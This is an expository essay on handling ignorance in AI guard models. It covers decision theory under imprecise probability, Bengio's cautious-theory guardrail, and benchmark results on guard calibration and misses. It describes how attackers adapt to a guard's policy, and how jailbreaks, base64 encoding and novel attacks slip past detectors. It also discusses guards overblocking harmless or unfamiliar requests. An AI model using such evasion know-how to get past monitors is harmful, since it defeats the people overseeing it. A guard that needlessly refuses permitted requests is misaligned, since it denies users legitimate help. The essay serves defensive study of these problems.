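Mass functions are convenient when evidence supports a group of outcomes without distinguishing among them, such as "weapons or malware, but not self-harm". An ordinary Dirichlet distribution counts cases for each category separately, so it cannot represent such evidence, though Gao and colleagues describe an extension of subjective logic that can. However, a mass function has no base rate. For B it gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so a system that must allow or block the request needs another rule to decide.

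Subjective logic supplies the missing number and records ignorance separately alongside it, which makes it the easiest of the four to add to an existing guard model. However, someone must choose a base rate for requests unlike any seen before, and for B the projected probability equals that base rate.

Since a Beta distribution contains the same information as a two-outcome opinion, recording ignorance separately doesn't require giving up exact probabilities. Precise Bayesians and advocates of imprecise probability disagree about how to use that record. A and B have the same average probability of harm, so a precise Bayesian must treat them alike in a single decision that depends only on expected harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, resilience alone can't justify the common preference for bets with more evidence behind the same odds, as with Hill's second urn. Advocates of imprecise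 probability consider that preference reasonable.

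## Arguments over whether ignorance should change the decision

The best argument for a single score is a short calculation. Suppose that allowing a harmful request (a miss) costs 20, in whatever units the operator prefers, and that blocking a harmless one costs 5. If the probability of harm is $p$, allowing costs $20p$ on average and blocking costs $5(1-p)$, so blocking is cheaper when $p$ is above 0.2. A guard model that is unsure of $p$ can hold a distribution over harm rates, but the expected costs depend only on the mean of that distribution:

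$$E[20p] = 20\,E[p], \qquad E[5(1-p)] = 5\,(1-E[p])$$

Requests A and B both have a mean harm probability of 0.01, so the expected loss is 0.20 for allowing either one and 4.95 for blocking either one. An operator who blocked B merely because the classifier had no precedents for it would accept an expected loss of 4.95 to avoid one of 0.20.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't change this, as long as every review costs the same and the reviewer is always right. The engineer C. K. Chow, working on character recognition, showed in 1957 and 1970 that the best rule in such cases is to decline to classify when the probability of the most likely label is too low. If a review costs 1, a guard model should allow requests that score below 0.05, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to review, so it allows both A and B. Under Chow's rule, the model abstains on middling scores whatever the reason for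 them. A review that costs more than 4 is never worthwhile, because even at a score of 0.2, where the choice is hardest, allowing and blocking each have an expected cost of only 4.

### When a question is worth asking

A perfect reviewer removes all doubt about any request, so the value of a review depends only on the request's score. Checks that take less effort, such as asking the user a clarifying question, vary in how much they reveal. Suppose the delay and annoyance of a question count as a loss of 0.5, and two requests, C and D, both score 0.1. C is a familiar kind of request. A tenth of such requests are harmful, and experience shows that users with bad intentions answer the question the same way as everyone else. D contains a passage in a notation that is new to the guard, and the question is a request to restate it in plain language. The answer has a 1 in 9 chance of raising D's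 score to 0.9, and otherwise the score will drop to 0.

| Action | Cost for C | Cost for D |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Block | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ask, then decide | 2.5 | 0.56 |

If the guard asks about C, it incurs the loss from asking and then allows the request anyway. If it asks about D, it can then allow the request at no risk eight times in nine. The ninth time it blocks the request, with an average loss of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Including the loss from asking, the expected total for D is 0.5 + 0.5/9, or about 0.56. The guard should therefore allow C without asking and ask about D, although their scores are the same.

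The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes things worse on average for someone who has exact probabilities and minimises expected loss. But the information doesn't help if it can't change the action. For example, if the answer could only move D's score to 0.05 or 0.15, the guard would allow the request either way.

So one score isn't enough to decide whether to ask the user a question, but one exact probability distribution is, if it also covers how users would answer. The relevant quantity is how far an answer would move the score, which is not quite the same as ignorance. The question about a lethal dose of painkillers, for example, involves conflicting evidence rather than ignorance, and asking who wants to know might settle it. Ignorance is still a useful sign that an answer might move the score a lot, though less so if attackers can lie.

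### Requests that come again

Learning whether a whole kind of request is harmful can be much more useful than learning about a single request. Suppose 1,000 requests of B's kind will arrive, with a 99% chance that they are all harmless and a 1% chance that they are all harmful. Allowing them all has an expected loss of 200. Reviewing the first one adds a loss of 1 and shows whether the rest are harmful. Allowing 1,000 requests of A's kind also has an expected loss of 200, but reviewing one of them reduces that by only 0.20, which is less than the loss of 1 from the review. For B's kind, the review is worthwhile if the operator expects more than five such requests. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it evaluates each request separately.

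The argument for one score also assumes that the score is right on average. Distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the inputs it meets in use, can make the score badly wrong for requests like B. If 25% of the unfamiliar requests that score 0.01 turn out to be harmful, the operator should block them. A defender of single scores can reply that the operator should instead correct the score, by giving the classifier a measure of unfamiliarity and training it to output 0.25 for these requests. That is a good reply when there are enough labelled examples of unfamiliar requests, but the correction may not fit the unfamiliar requests that arrive later. Both approaches also require measuring unfamiliarity.

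When attackers adapt, the average harm rate among unfamiliar requests depends on the guard's own policy. Suppose 10,000 unfamiliar requests arrive each day and 100 of them are harmful. At that 1% rate, the guard allows them all. Attackers notice and send 2,500 more harmful requests. Now 2,600 out of 12,500 are harmful, or 21%, and blocking becomes the better choice.

Suspicion of an opponent may also explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No exact probabilities fit both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a suggestion by the economists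 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people bet as though whoever offers the bet could manipulate the odds. A model with exact probabilities can produce the same choices if it includes such an opponent. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the idea that aversion to unknown odds is desirable. If the challenge succeeds, it removes the main practical reason for using imprecise probability in decisions. Assuming an opponent is often justified for a guard model, though, because some users choose their requests to exploit it.

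### Rules for sets of probabilities

Someone who gives B a probability range from 0 to 1 has no mean to put into the cost formula, so they need another decision rule. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* sets out five. The table restates them in terms of costs and applies them to B. The expected cost is between 0 and 20 for allowing and between 0 and 5 for blocking, while a perfect review costs 1.

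| Rule | An action is permissible if | Permissible for B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Γ-maximin) | No alternative has a lower worst expected cost | Review |
| Best case (Γ-maximax) | No alternative has a lower best expected cost | Allow or block |
| E-admissibility | Some probability in the set makes it at least as good as every alternative | All three |
| Maximality | For each alternative, some probability in the set makes it at least as good as that one | All three |
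| Interval dominance | Its best expected cost is no higher than the worst expected cost of any alternative | All three |

For A, with a range of 0.010 to 0.012, all five rules say to allow.

E-admissibility and maximality differ when an option is a compromise. Suppose a review has an expected loss of 4.5. At any given probability of harm $p$, either allowing or blocking has an expected loss of 4 or less, so E-admissibility rules out the review. Maximality permits it, because the review beats allowing if $p$ is high and beats blocking if $p$ is low. The worst-case rule requires the review even though no single estimate of the risk could justify it, because allowing and blocking each have a worst-case loss of at least 5.

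The last three rules give no guidance about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends this, arguing that being undecided between two options is different from finding them equally good, and that imprecise probability should be able to represent the difference. That is reasonable as an account of belief, but a guard model has to act on the request, so in practice the decision would depend on a tie-breaking rule.

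The worst-case rule gives an answer, and it becomes less cautious as evidence comes in. In Walley's model for counts with a prior weight of 2, the upper probability of harm after $s$ harmless cases and no harmful ones is $2/(s+2)$. The worst expected loss from allowing falls to 1, the loss assigned to a review, when $s$ reaches 38. A guard would therefore send about 38 requests of each new harmless kind to review before it allowed them. Without reviewers, it would block at first and need more than six harmless examples before it allowed any. It might never get those examples, because nobody finds out whether blocked requests were harmless.

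### Elga's two bets

A permissive rule can let you miss a guaranteed gain when several decisions come in a row. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines that someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If you have an exact probability of rain, you will take at least one bet, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second is favourable above 40%. But if your probability is a range from 10% to 80%, a permissive rule lets you refuse each bet in turn and miss the $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities. Betting according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, would avoid the problem, but Elga objects that this would defeat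 the purpose of having a range.

Chandler replies that this reasoning ignores your knowledge that the second bet is coming. When you evaluate the first bet, you should consider what you are likely to do about the second. If you apply the worst-case rule to complete plans, you take both bets, because that gains $5 whatever happens, while refusing both gains nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elga has since acknowledged that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele go further and argue that refusing both can be permissible.

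A guard model makes thousands of decisions a day, so small inconsistencies could add up. Here too, the remedy is to compare policies over the whole stream of requests instead of judging each request separately. Elga's complaint about the midpoint is less worrying for an operator than for a philosopher, because an operator can use one number to decide what to allow and still use the width of the range to decide what to review.

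### Unwelcome evidence and inertia

Dilation can give someone a reason to avoid free evidence. In White's puzzle about the painted coin, looking at the coin widens the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a bet on heads wins 15 or loses 10. Before looking, the bet is worth 2.5 on average. After looking, the worst case is a loss of 10, so someone who follows the worst-case rule refuses the bet, whichever side is showing. If they foresaw this, they would pay up to 2.5 not to look, contrary to Good's result for exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele suggest that part of Good's result can be preserved.

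Something similar could happen with a guard model. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of request are known to be harmful, so allowing one carries an average loss of 2. The operator then adds a new detector without knowing how often it raises an alarm or what its alarms mean. The range for the probability of harm could widen to between 0 and 1 whether or not the detector raises an alarm. The worst-case rule would then block every such request, for an average loss of 4.5 instead of 2. An operator can avoid this by fixing the policy in advance and ignoring the detector until someone has tested it.

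Defenders of imprecise probability point out that the range only summarizes a set of probabilities. In the coin puzzle, every member of the committee updates correctly. The set after one side comes up differs from the set after the other, although both give heads a range of 0 to 1. On that view, a guard that reports only the ends of a range discards information.

If a set of priors includes every possible prior, evidence can't narrow it. This problem, called belief inertia, is more serious for a system that is meant to learn. James Joyce accepts belief inertia, arguing that if you know nothing about a coin, you also don't know how its tosses should change your mind. For those who disagree, he suggests excluding priors that start too close to 0 or 1 and priors that rule out some biases of the coin.

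Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, proves that restricting where priors start doesn't guarantee that the range of probabilities will narrow with evidence. If every prior must start between 0.1 and 0.9, one that qualifies is a Beta distribution worth 9,500 heads and 2,000 tails, which puts the probability of heads at 0.83. After 500 heads and 500 tails, it still puts it at 0.80. Priors worth more tosses move even less, and together they keep every value from 0.1 to 0.9 in the range, however many tosses there are. The solution is to limit how many cases a prior can be worth, as Walley's model does. The evidence doesn't determine whether the limit should be 2 or 100, which is a problem for philosophers who want the evidence alone to determine the set of priors, but an engineer can try several limits and see which works best.

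Another proposal, Alpha Cut, discards any prior that gave the evidence a much lower probability than the best prior did. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) show that this makes it possible to learn when starting from total ignorance, but sometimes too little. For a coin that always lands heads, with the cutoff at 0.75, the range of probabilities for heads narrows to 0.75 to 1 after one toss and is no narrower after 200.

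### A test over short runs

In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis use a simulation to compare how well players bet with exact and imprecise probabilities. Computer players bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, they see four tosses and then bet on the next one or abstain. A random price $c$ between 0 and 1 sets the stakes. A bet on heads wins $1-c$ or loses $c$, and a bet on tails wins $c$ or loses $1-c$. Each test lasts 1,000 games, and the players remember every toss. One player, called Stan, has exact probabilities and starts with a flat prior, equivalent to having seen one head and one tail. The imprecise players start with a set of priors and follow one of nine decision rules.

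Stan made the highest average profit, with a clear lead when the coin was strongly biased. With other biases, some imprecise players matched Stan's average profit, but none exceeded it. Stan was also the least likely to be losing money overall, which is surprising because caution is supposed to be the strength of imprecise methods. Some losses are unavoidable in this game, and Stan's early winnings covered them.

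Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, give an example in which players with the same evidence bet differently because they use different decision rules. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the imprecise range for the probability of heads is 0.20 to 0.98. At a price of 0.55, the worst-case player abstains. A player that gives three quarters of the weight to the best case bets on heads. A player that uses the value in the range closest to 0.5 bets on tails, and one that follows interval dominance chooses at random among heads, tails and abstaining. Stan, a player that uses a single probability of 0.93, bets on heads. The worst-case player abstained in about 77 of every 1,000 games and missed profits that Stan made. The player that chose at random had net losses most often, by a wide margin. Players that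 updated with Dempster's rule had a slightly narrower range in the example, 0.21 to 0.98, but did no better.

The slow learning seems to come more from the choice of priors than from imprecision. The most extreme priors in the set were equivalent to having already seen 99 heads and 1 tail, or the reverse, so 25 tosses could not move them far. Walley's model with a prior weight of 2 starts with an even wider range, 0 to 1, but the same 25 tosses would narrow it to between 0.89 and 0.96. All of the rules in the example would then bet on heads. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that Stan owes his success to a good prior, and that a player with exact probabilities but a badly biased prior can do worse than the imprecise players.

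The game is also easier than a guard model's work. The coin's bias never changes, the players see every toss even when they abstain, and no opponent chooses the coin. Players also have four relevant observations before their first bet, while the guard has none for request B. When the same kinds of request recur and reviewers label them, the simulation is a good reason to prefer a classifier that learns quickly over one that stays cautious for long. Radzvilas and colleagues themselves suggest that methods for representing ignorance may do better when the structure of the problem is uncertain.

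### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an AI agent's suggested action if the risk of harm could be too high. The system considers many theories of how the world works, each with an exact probability $P(\tau \mid D)$ given the data $D$. It then takes the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. The usual estimate averages over the theories, which can hide a correct minority that predicts harm. Taking the highest risk predicted by any theory at all, however implausible, would be safe but would rule out almost every action.

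To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them from most to least probable and keep theory number $n$ if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories above it:

$$T_\alpha = \Bigl\{\tau_n : P(\tau_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)\Bigr\}$$

If $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is its prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every point in time:

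$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in T_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

The proof relies on the fact that data rarely make the true theory seem much less probable. The inverse of the true theory's probability, $1/P(\tau^* \mid D)$, does not rise on average as data come in, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If it never grows that much, the true theory's probability stays above $\alpha$, so the theory stays in the set. The maximum risk over the set is then at least the risk that the true theory predicts.

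For request B, the method can give a different answer from the average. Suppose there are two theories: that all requests of B's kind are harmless, with probability 0.99, and that all are harmful, with probability 0.01. The average risk is 0.01, so a guard that uses the average allows B. A 95% guarantee that covers the second theory needs an $\alpha$ below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The second theory then stays in the set, the bound is 1, and the guard blocks B. For A, a thousand precedents have made every theory with a high harm rate implausible, so the bound stays far below 0.2 and the guard allows it. The method in effect applies the worst-case rule to a set that shrinks as evidence accumulates, so inertia is much less of a problem.

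Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small game with ten possible actions, each with an unknown average reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with safety. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The experiment didn't show a better balance between safety and usefulness, and the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

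The guarantee also depends on giving the true theory a prior probability above zero, so it does not cover a new type of attack that none of the theories describes. It weakens as the true theory's prior probability shrinks. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. A realistic model of how people misuse chatbots would have far more theories and need a much smaller $\alpha$, at which almost any alarming story would count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

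A working system would also have to estimate these probabilities with a neural network. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects more computing power to bring such estimates closer to the true values. He also asks how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in the estimate. Attackers look for the same weakness in a guard model.

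### Which way to err

A guard that has no evidence about a request and can't ask about it or have it reviewed must still allow or block it, and neither default stays best for long once attackers respond. In the example with 10,000 unfamiliar requests a day, 1% of them harmful, allowing everything produces a loss of 2,000 and blocking everything a loss of 49,500. Once attackers learn that the guard allows these requests and add 2,500 harmful ones, the loss from allowing rises to 52,000, while the loss from blocking stays at 49,500. But if blocking then drives the attackers away, the operator is accepting a loss of 49,500 to prevent a loss of 2,000.

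Blocking also affects some people much more than others. The guard would block most of what someone wrote in a language that is rare in the training data, or about an obscure speciality, but would rarely block users with ordinary questions. An expected-loss calculation treats a hundred wrongful blocks the same whether they fall on one person or on a hundred. An operator who cares about the difference should give more weight to repeated blocks of the same person, which favours allowing, or at least asking, when the possible harm is modest.

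When the possible harm is extreme, the single score may be enough. If the loss from a miss is 10,000 instead of 20, blocking has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.0005. A and B both score 0.01, so the guard should block both, and recording which one it has less evidence about would not change that decision.

A separate record of ignorance is more useful for harms between these extremes, because the operator can use it to choose which requests to review. Reviewing all 10,000 unfamiliar requests would cost 10,000 a day, five times as much as allowing them, while reviewing a random 5% would cost 500. Reviewers would find about 5 harmful requests among the 500 they checked on a normal day, and about 130 among 625 on the day of the attack. The operator could then start blocking requests or asking questions before the attackers had sent many more.

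## Measurements of guard models that give one score

An operator who can review only some requests could start with the guard model's least confident verdicts. This needs no new method, because any guard that outputs a probability also provides a measure of confidence. But it can replace a separate record of ignorance only if guards are less confident on unfamiliar material. Benchmarks show how confidence relates to mistakes, and some also show how guards handle unfamiliar material.

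### Confidence and accuracy

In 2024, Liu and colleagues posted the first broad measurement of calibration in guard models, covering nine models and twelve datasets. All nine guards judge responses, and six also judge prompts. Several gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average expected calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 14.4% on prompts, for a guard called WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses. Errors varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data but 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, which means it passed a large share of them with high confidence.

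Liu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Most of this error must have come from underconfidence, meaning that verdicts were correct more often than their confidence scores implied. An F1 score that high means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 points. WildGuard seems to have caught many disguised requests with low confidence, which is reasonable for unfamiliar material. The calibration error doesn't show this because it counts underconfidence and overconfidence alike.

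The study's most direct test of ignorance was a prompt containing only a space. The researchers then replaced the space with the word "unsafe". The table gives the probability of "safe" for each prompt.

| Guard | Blank prompt | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 53.1% | 16.5% |
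| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 29.4% | 9.5% |

A blank prompt contains no evidence about what the user wants, so these scores, which range from 29.4% to 99.5%, are close to pure defaults. The high scores are defensible because a blank prompt is harmless. A guard may respond quite differently to a strange request than to a blank one. But someone who saw only WildGuard's score of 99.5% couldn't tell that the prompt was blank.

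One correction, contextual calibration, treats this default as a bias. It divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets for blank input, and then rescales, so that a blank prompt scores exactly 50%. This slightly reduced the average calibration error on prompts for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard's error rose because the correction turns some of its confident "safe" verdicts into "unsafe" ones. For example, a 99% probability of "safe" falls to 33%, since WildGuard gives a blank prompt an even higher probability of "safe".

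### Errors in opposite directions

Average calibration also does not show which way a classifier errs. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu put seven existing safety benchmarks into one format, with about 200 items from each, half harmful and half harmless. Six general-purpose language models had to flag each item or leave it alone. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

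OLMo nevertheless had one of the lowest calibration errors, 12.7%. Hu also calculated the error for each class separately and found 6% on harmless items and 31% on harmful ones. An operator mainly worried about wrong "safe" verdicts would learn more from the 31% figure than from the average.

Some of these tendencies have little to do with the content being classified. The models answered by choosing option A or B, and Hu retested four of them on three benchmarks with the letters swapped. The main type of error reversed in four of the twelve cases. On a set of moral judgements, OLMo originally missed 80% of the immoral actions and flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and flagged 73%. Many of the verdicts apparently came from a preference for one letter, but their probabilities looked like any others.

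Hu also ran four dedicated guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out the one on moral judgements.

| System | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the average general model. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks that share their names. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm. A "safe" result from ShieldGemma may mean only that the item is not one of those four types.

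### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}$$

If the raw score for "unsafe" is 6 higher than the score for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 99.8% without scaling and 73% with a $T$ of 6. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples. Scaling doesn't change the verdicts, because the label with the higher raw score still has the higher probability.

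Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, all above 1, so all six models had been overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration errors by factors of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's error, for example, fell from about 20% to 3.5%.

Liu and colleagues had much less success when they fitted a temperature on one dataset and used it on others. They fitted it on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama Guard's error fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 68.1% to 66.7% on HarmBench. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%. The two studies used different models, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but the pattern is expected. A temperature fitted on familiar requests corrects the average confidence on those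 requests, and an operator has no labelled examples of the kinds of request nobody has seen yet.

No temperature would separate request A from request B, because equal scores stay equal after scaling. Scaling all verdicts with one temperature also keeps them in the same order of confidence, so an operator who reviews the least confident tenth will review the same items as before.

### Risk and coverage

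When an operator uses a guard model's confidence scores to choose cases for human review, the order of the scores matters more than their values. Suppose the guard decides the cases in which it is most confident and human reviewers decide the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the guard decides, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. As coverage falls, risk drops quickly if confidence predicts mistakes well and stays the same if confidence is unrelated to mistakes.

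The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number. With $N$ verdicts sorted from most to least confident, let $c_i$ be 1 if verdict $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The risk after keeping the first $k$ verdicts, and the area, are

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-c_i), \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R(k)$$

A lower area is better. For example, a guard that gets one of four verdicts wrong has an accuracy of 75%, regardless of how confident it is in each verdict. If it is least confident in the wrong one, the four risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area is about 0.06. If it is most confident in the wrong one, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area is about 0.52.

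Across Hu's six general-purpose models, the average error rate was 26% when the models decided every case. When reviewers took the least confident half, the error rate on the remaining half was 15%. Reviewing a random half would have left it at 26%. Confidence therefore helped identify mistakes, but how much it helped depended on the model. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, even though the two models had similarly low calibration error.

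The four guards had areas between 0.07 and 0.17, and ShieldGemma's was the worst. The general models averaged 0.14. A guard that misses harms outside its policy may well do so with high confidence, in which case reviewing its least confident verdicts would not find those harms.

### Predicting mistakes from outside

Some guards return only a verdict, with no probability. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, train a separate model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct from the text and the verdict alone. They aim to monitor guards on private data that nobody may inspect, but their design is also useful for testing performance on unfamiliar material. They collected 13 datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, attempts to extract information, and ordinary use. They held out each dataset in turn, trained the separate model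 on the other twelve, and tested it on the held-out one.

The three monitored guards did poorly on this mixture. Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time, Qwen3Guard 68% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard 69%. Most of the mistakes were misses. The guards passed 46% to 59% of the material they should have flagged, and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless material.

The most accurate predictor was GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model given instructions and ten examples. It correctly judged whether Granite Guardian was right in 84% of cases, compared with 58% for always trusting the guard. For the two stronger guards, the best improvements were 11 and 14 percentage points. But when a guard answers yes or no, predicting whether it is correct is the same task as classifying the text again, because a predictor that expects a "safe" verdict to be wrong has in effect classified the text as harmful. Part of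 the gain may therefore come from a stronger classifier checking a weaker one.

GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities, so the risk-coverage results come from smaller predictors. Without a predictor, the area under the curve equals the guard's error rate, which was between 0.33 and 0.44. The best predictors reduced the area to between 0.17 and 0.22. With 15% of the accepted verdicts wrong, the operator could keep 37.5% to 52% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. With a limit of 10%, the operator could keep 24% to 36%.

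These figures are respectable for data the predictors had never seen, but an operator couldn't set a policy directly from them. Faulkner and colleagues used the correct labels to find the 15% point, and an operator watching private traffic doesn't have those labels. The operator couldn't find it from the predictors' own probabilities either, because even the best calibrated predictor had an average calibration error of about 21% on held-out datasets. The researchers recommend using the scores for ranking, not as estimates of accuracy.

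A small neural network given only a text's embedding (a list of numbers summarizing what the text is about) ranked verdicts nearly as well as the best fine-tuned language model. This suggests that a guard's mistakes cluster in certain kinds of text, as they would if the guard were ignorant of whole kinds. The network learns from labelled mistakes, so it has the same difficulty as the guard with texts unlike any that either was trained on.

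### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing a threshold that is guaranteed to catch a chosen share of cases, however badly calibrated the scores are. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies it to attacks that unfold over a whole conversation. After each turn, the system scores the conversation, giving lower scores to more suspicious ones. It ends the conversation when the score drops to the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

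To set the threshold, the operator collects $n$ conversations in which someone attacked the chatbot and notes when each attack succeeded. The operator then chooses the lowest threshold that would have stopped at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of the attacks in time, where $\gamma$ is the promised share. With 60 attacks and a promised share of 90%, $(n+1)\gamma$ is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so the threshold must stop at least 55 of the 60.

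A simple argument about ranks shows why this works. Every attack has a lowest threshold that would stop it in time. If the next attack comes from the same source as the 60 collected ones, the threshold it requires is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 61st among all 61. A threshold that stops 55 of the 60 also stops the new attack if the new attack's required threshold ranks among the first 55, which has a probability of 55/61, or 90.2%. The argument holds however the system computes its scores.

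When a guard model's scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the method blocks more harmless conversations. Even a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy the guarantee. The method also blocks everything when it has too few examples. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 collected attacks, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested 23 models that judged instructions given to AI agents. With a target of missing at most 5% of the violations, the calibrated threshold blocked everything for every model. No model could have done better, because only half of the 35 violations were used for calibration, fewer than the 19 required. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the violations and wrongly blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

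The argument about ranks requires the attacks to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so any of the 61 was equally likely to be the new one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who hires attackers at random from a fixed pool. Each attacker may change tactics during a conversation, as long as the conversations as a whole come from the same pool.

A newly invented attack does not come from that pool. If a fifth of next month's attacks use a new method that the system scores as harmless, and it still stops 90% of the rest, it stops 72% overall. Collecting more attacks of the old kinds would make the threshold more precise but would not fix this. To test the effect, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the system on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The system usually stopped the promised share of attacks but sometimes fell short, for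 example when the scores came from a small classifier called Llama Prompt Guard 2. They list new attacks as one of their two main limitations.

One of their scores resembles a measure of ignorance. It is the average distance from the current message to the five nearest messages in a collection of harmless ones. With wrongful stops limited to 5%, a system that combined a guard with this distance, either by adding it to the guard's own score or by using it in a separate stopping rule, blocked more attacks than the guard alone in over 90% of comparisons. When people wrote the attacks and the chatbot was instructed to comply readily, 47% succeeded against the combined system and 56% against the best single guard. However, those attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so the distance may partly have reflected which collection a message came from.

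The design also uses unfamiliarity as evidence of harm. A strange but harmless conversation can get the same total as a familiar but suspicious one, and the system ends both. An operator who kept unfamiliarity separate from the total could respond to the strange conversation with a question instead of ending it.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, argue that ordinary testing establishes only "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". They used mathematical verification instead, drawing boxes around a classifier's internal representations of known toxic texts and calculating whether it would flag every point inside. All three classifiers they trained failed this test, although some points in a box may not correspond to any real text. Because the boxes enclose known examples, passing would not guarantee that a classifier flags a new kind of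 harm.

### When a detector finds nothing

Some products look for signs of a jailbreak instead of harmful content. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested several of them on undisguised harmful requests, about 30 in each of 11 categories. LLM Guard caught none in nine categories and about 3% in the other two. Meta's Prompt Guard caught none in six categories, including the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-4 caught every request in that category when simply asked to classify each request as harmful or benign.

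The same detectors reacted strongly to the form of a request. According to the project's blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, they flagged jailbreak templates even when the question inside was how to make hot chocolate. Unfamiliar disguises could also make a detector miss harmful requests. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught nothing written in base64, a standard way of encoding text.

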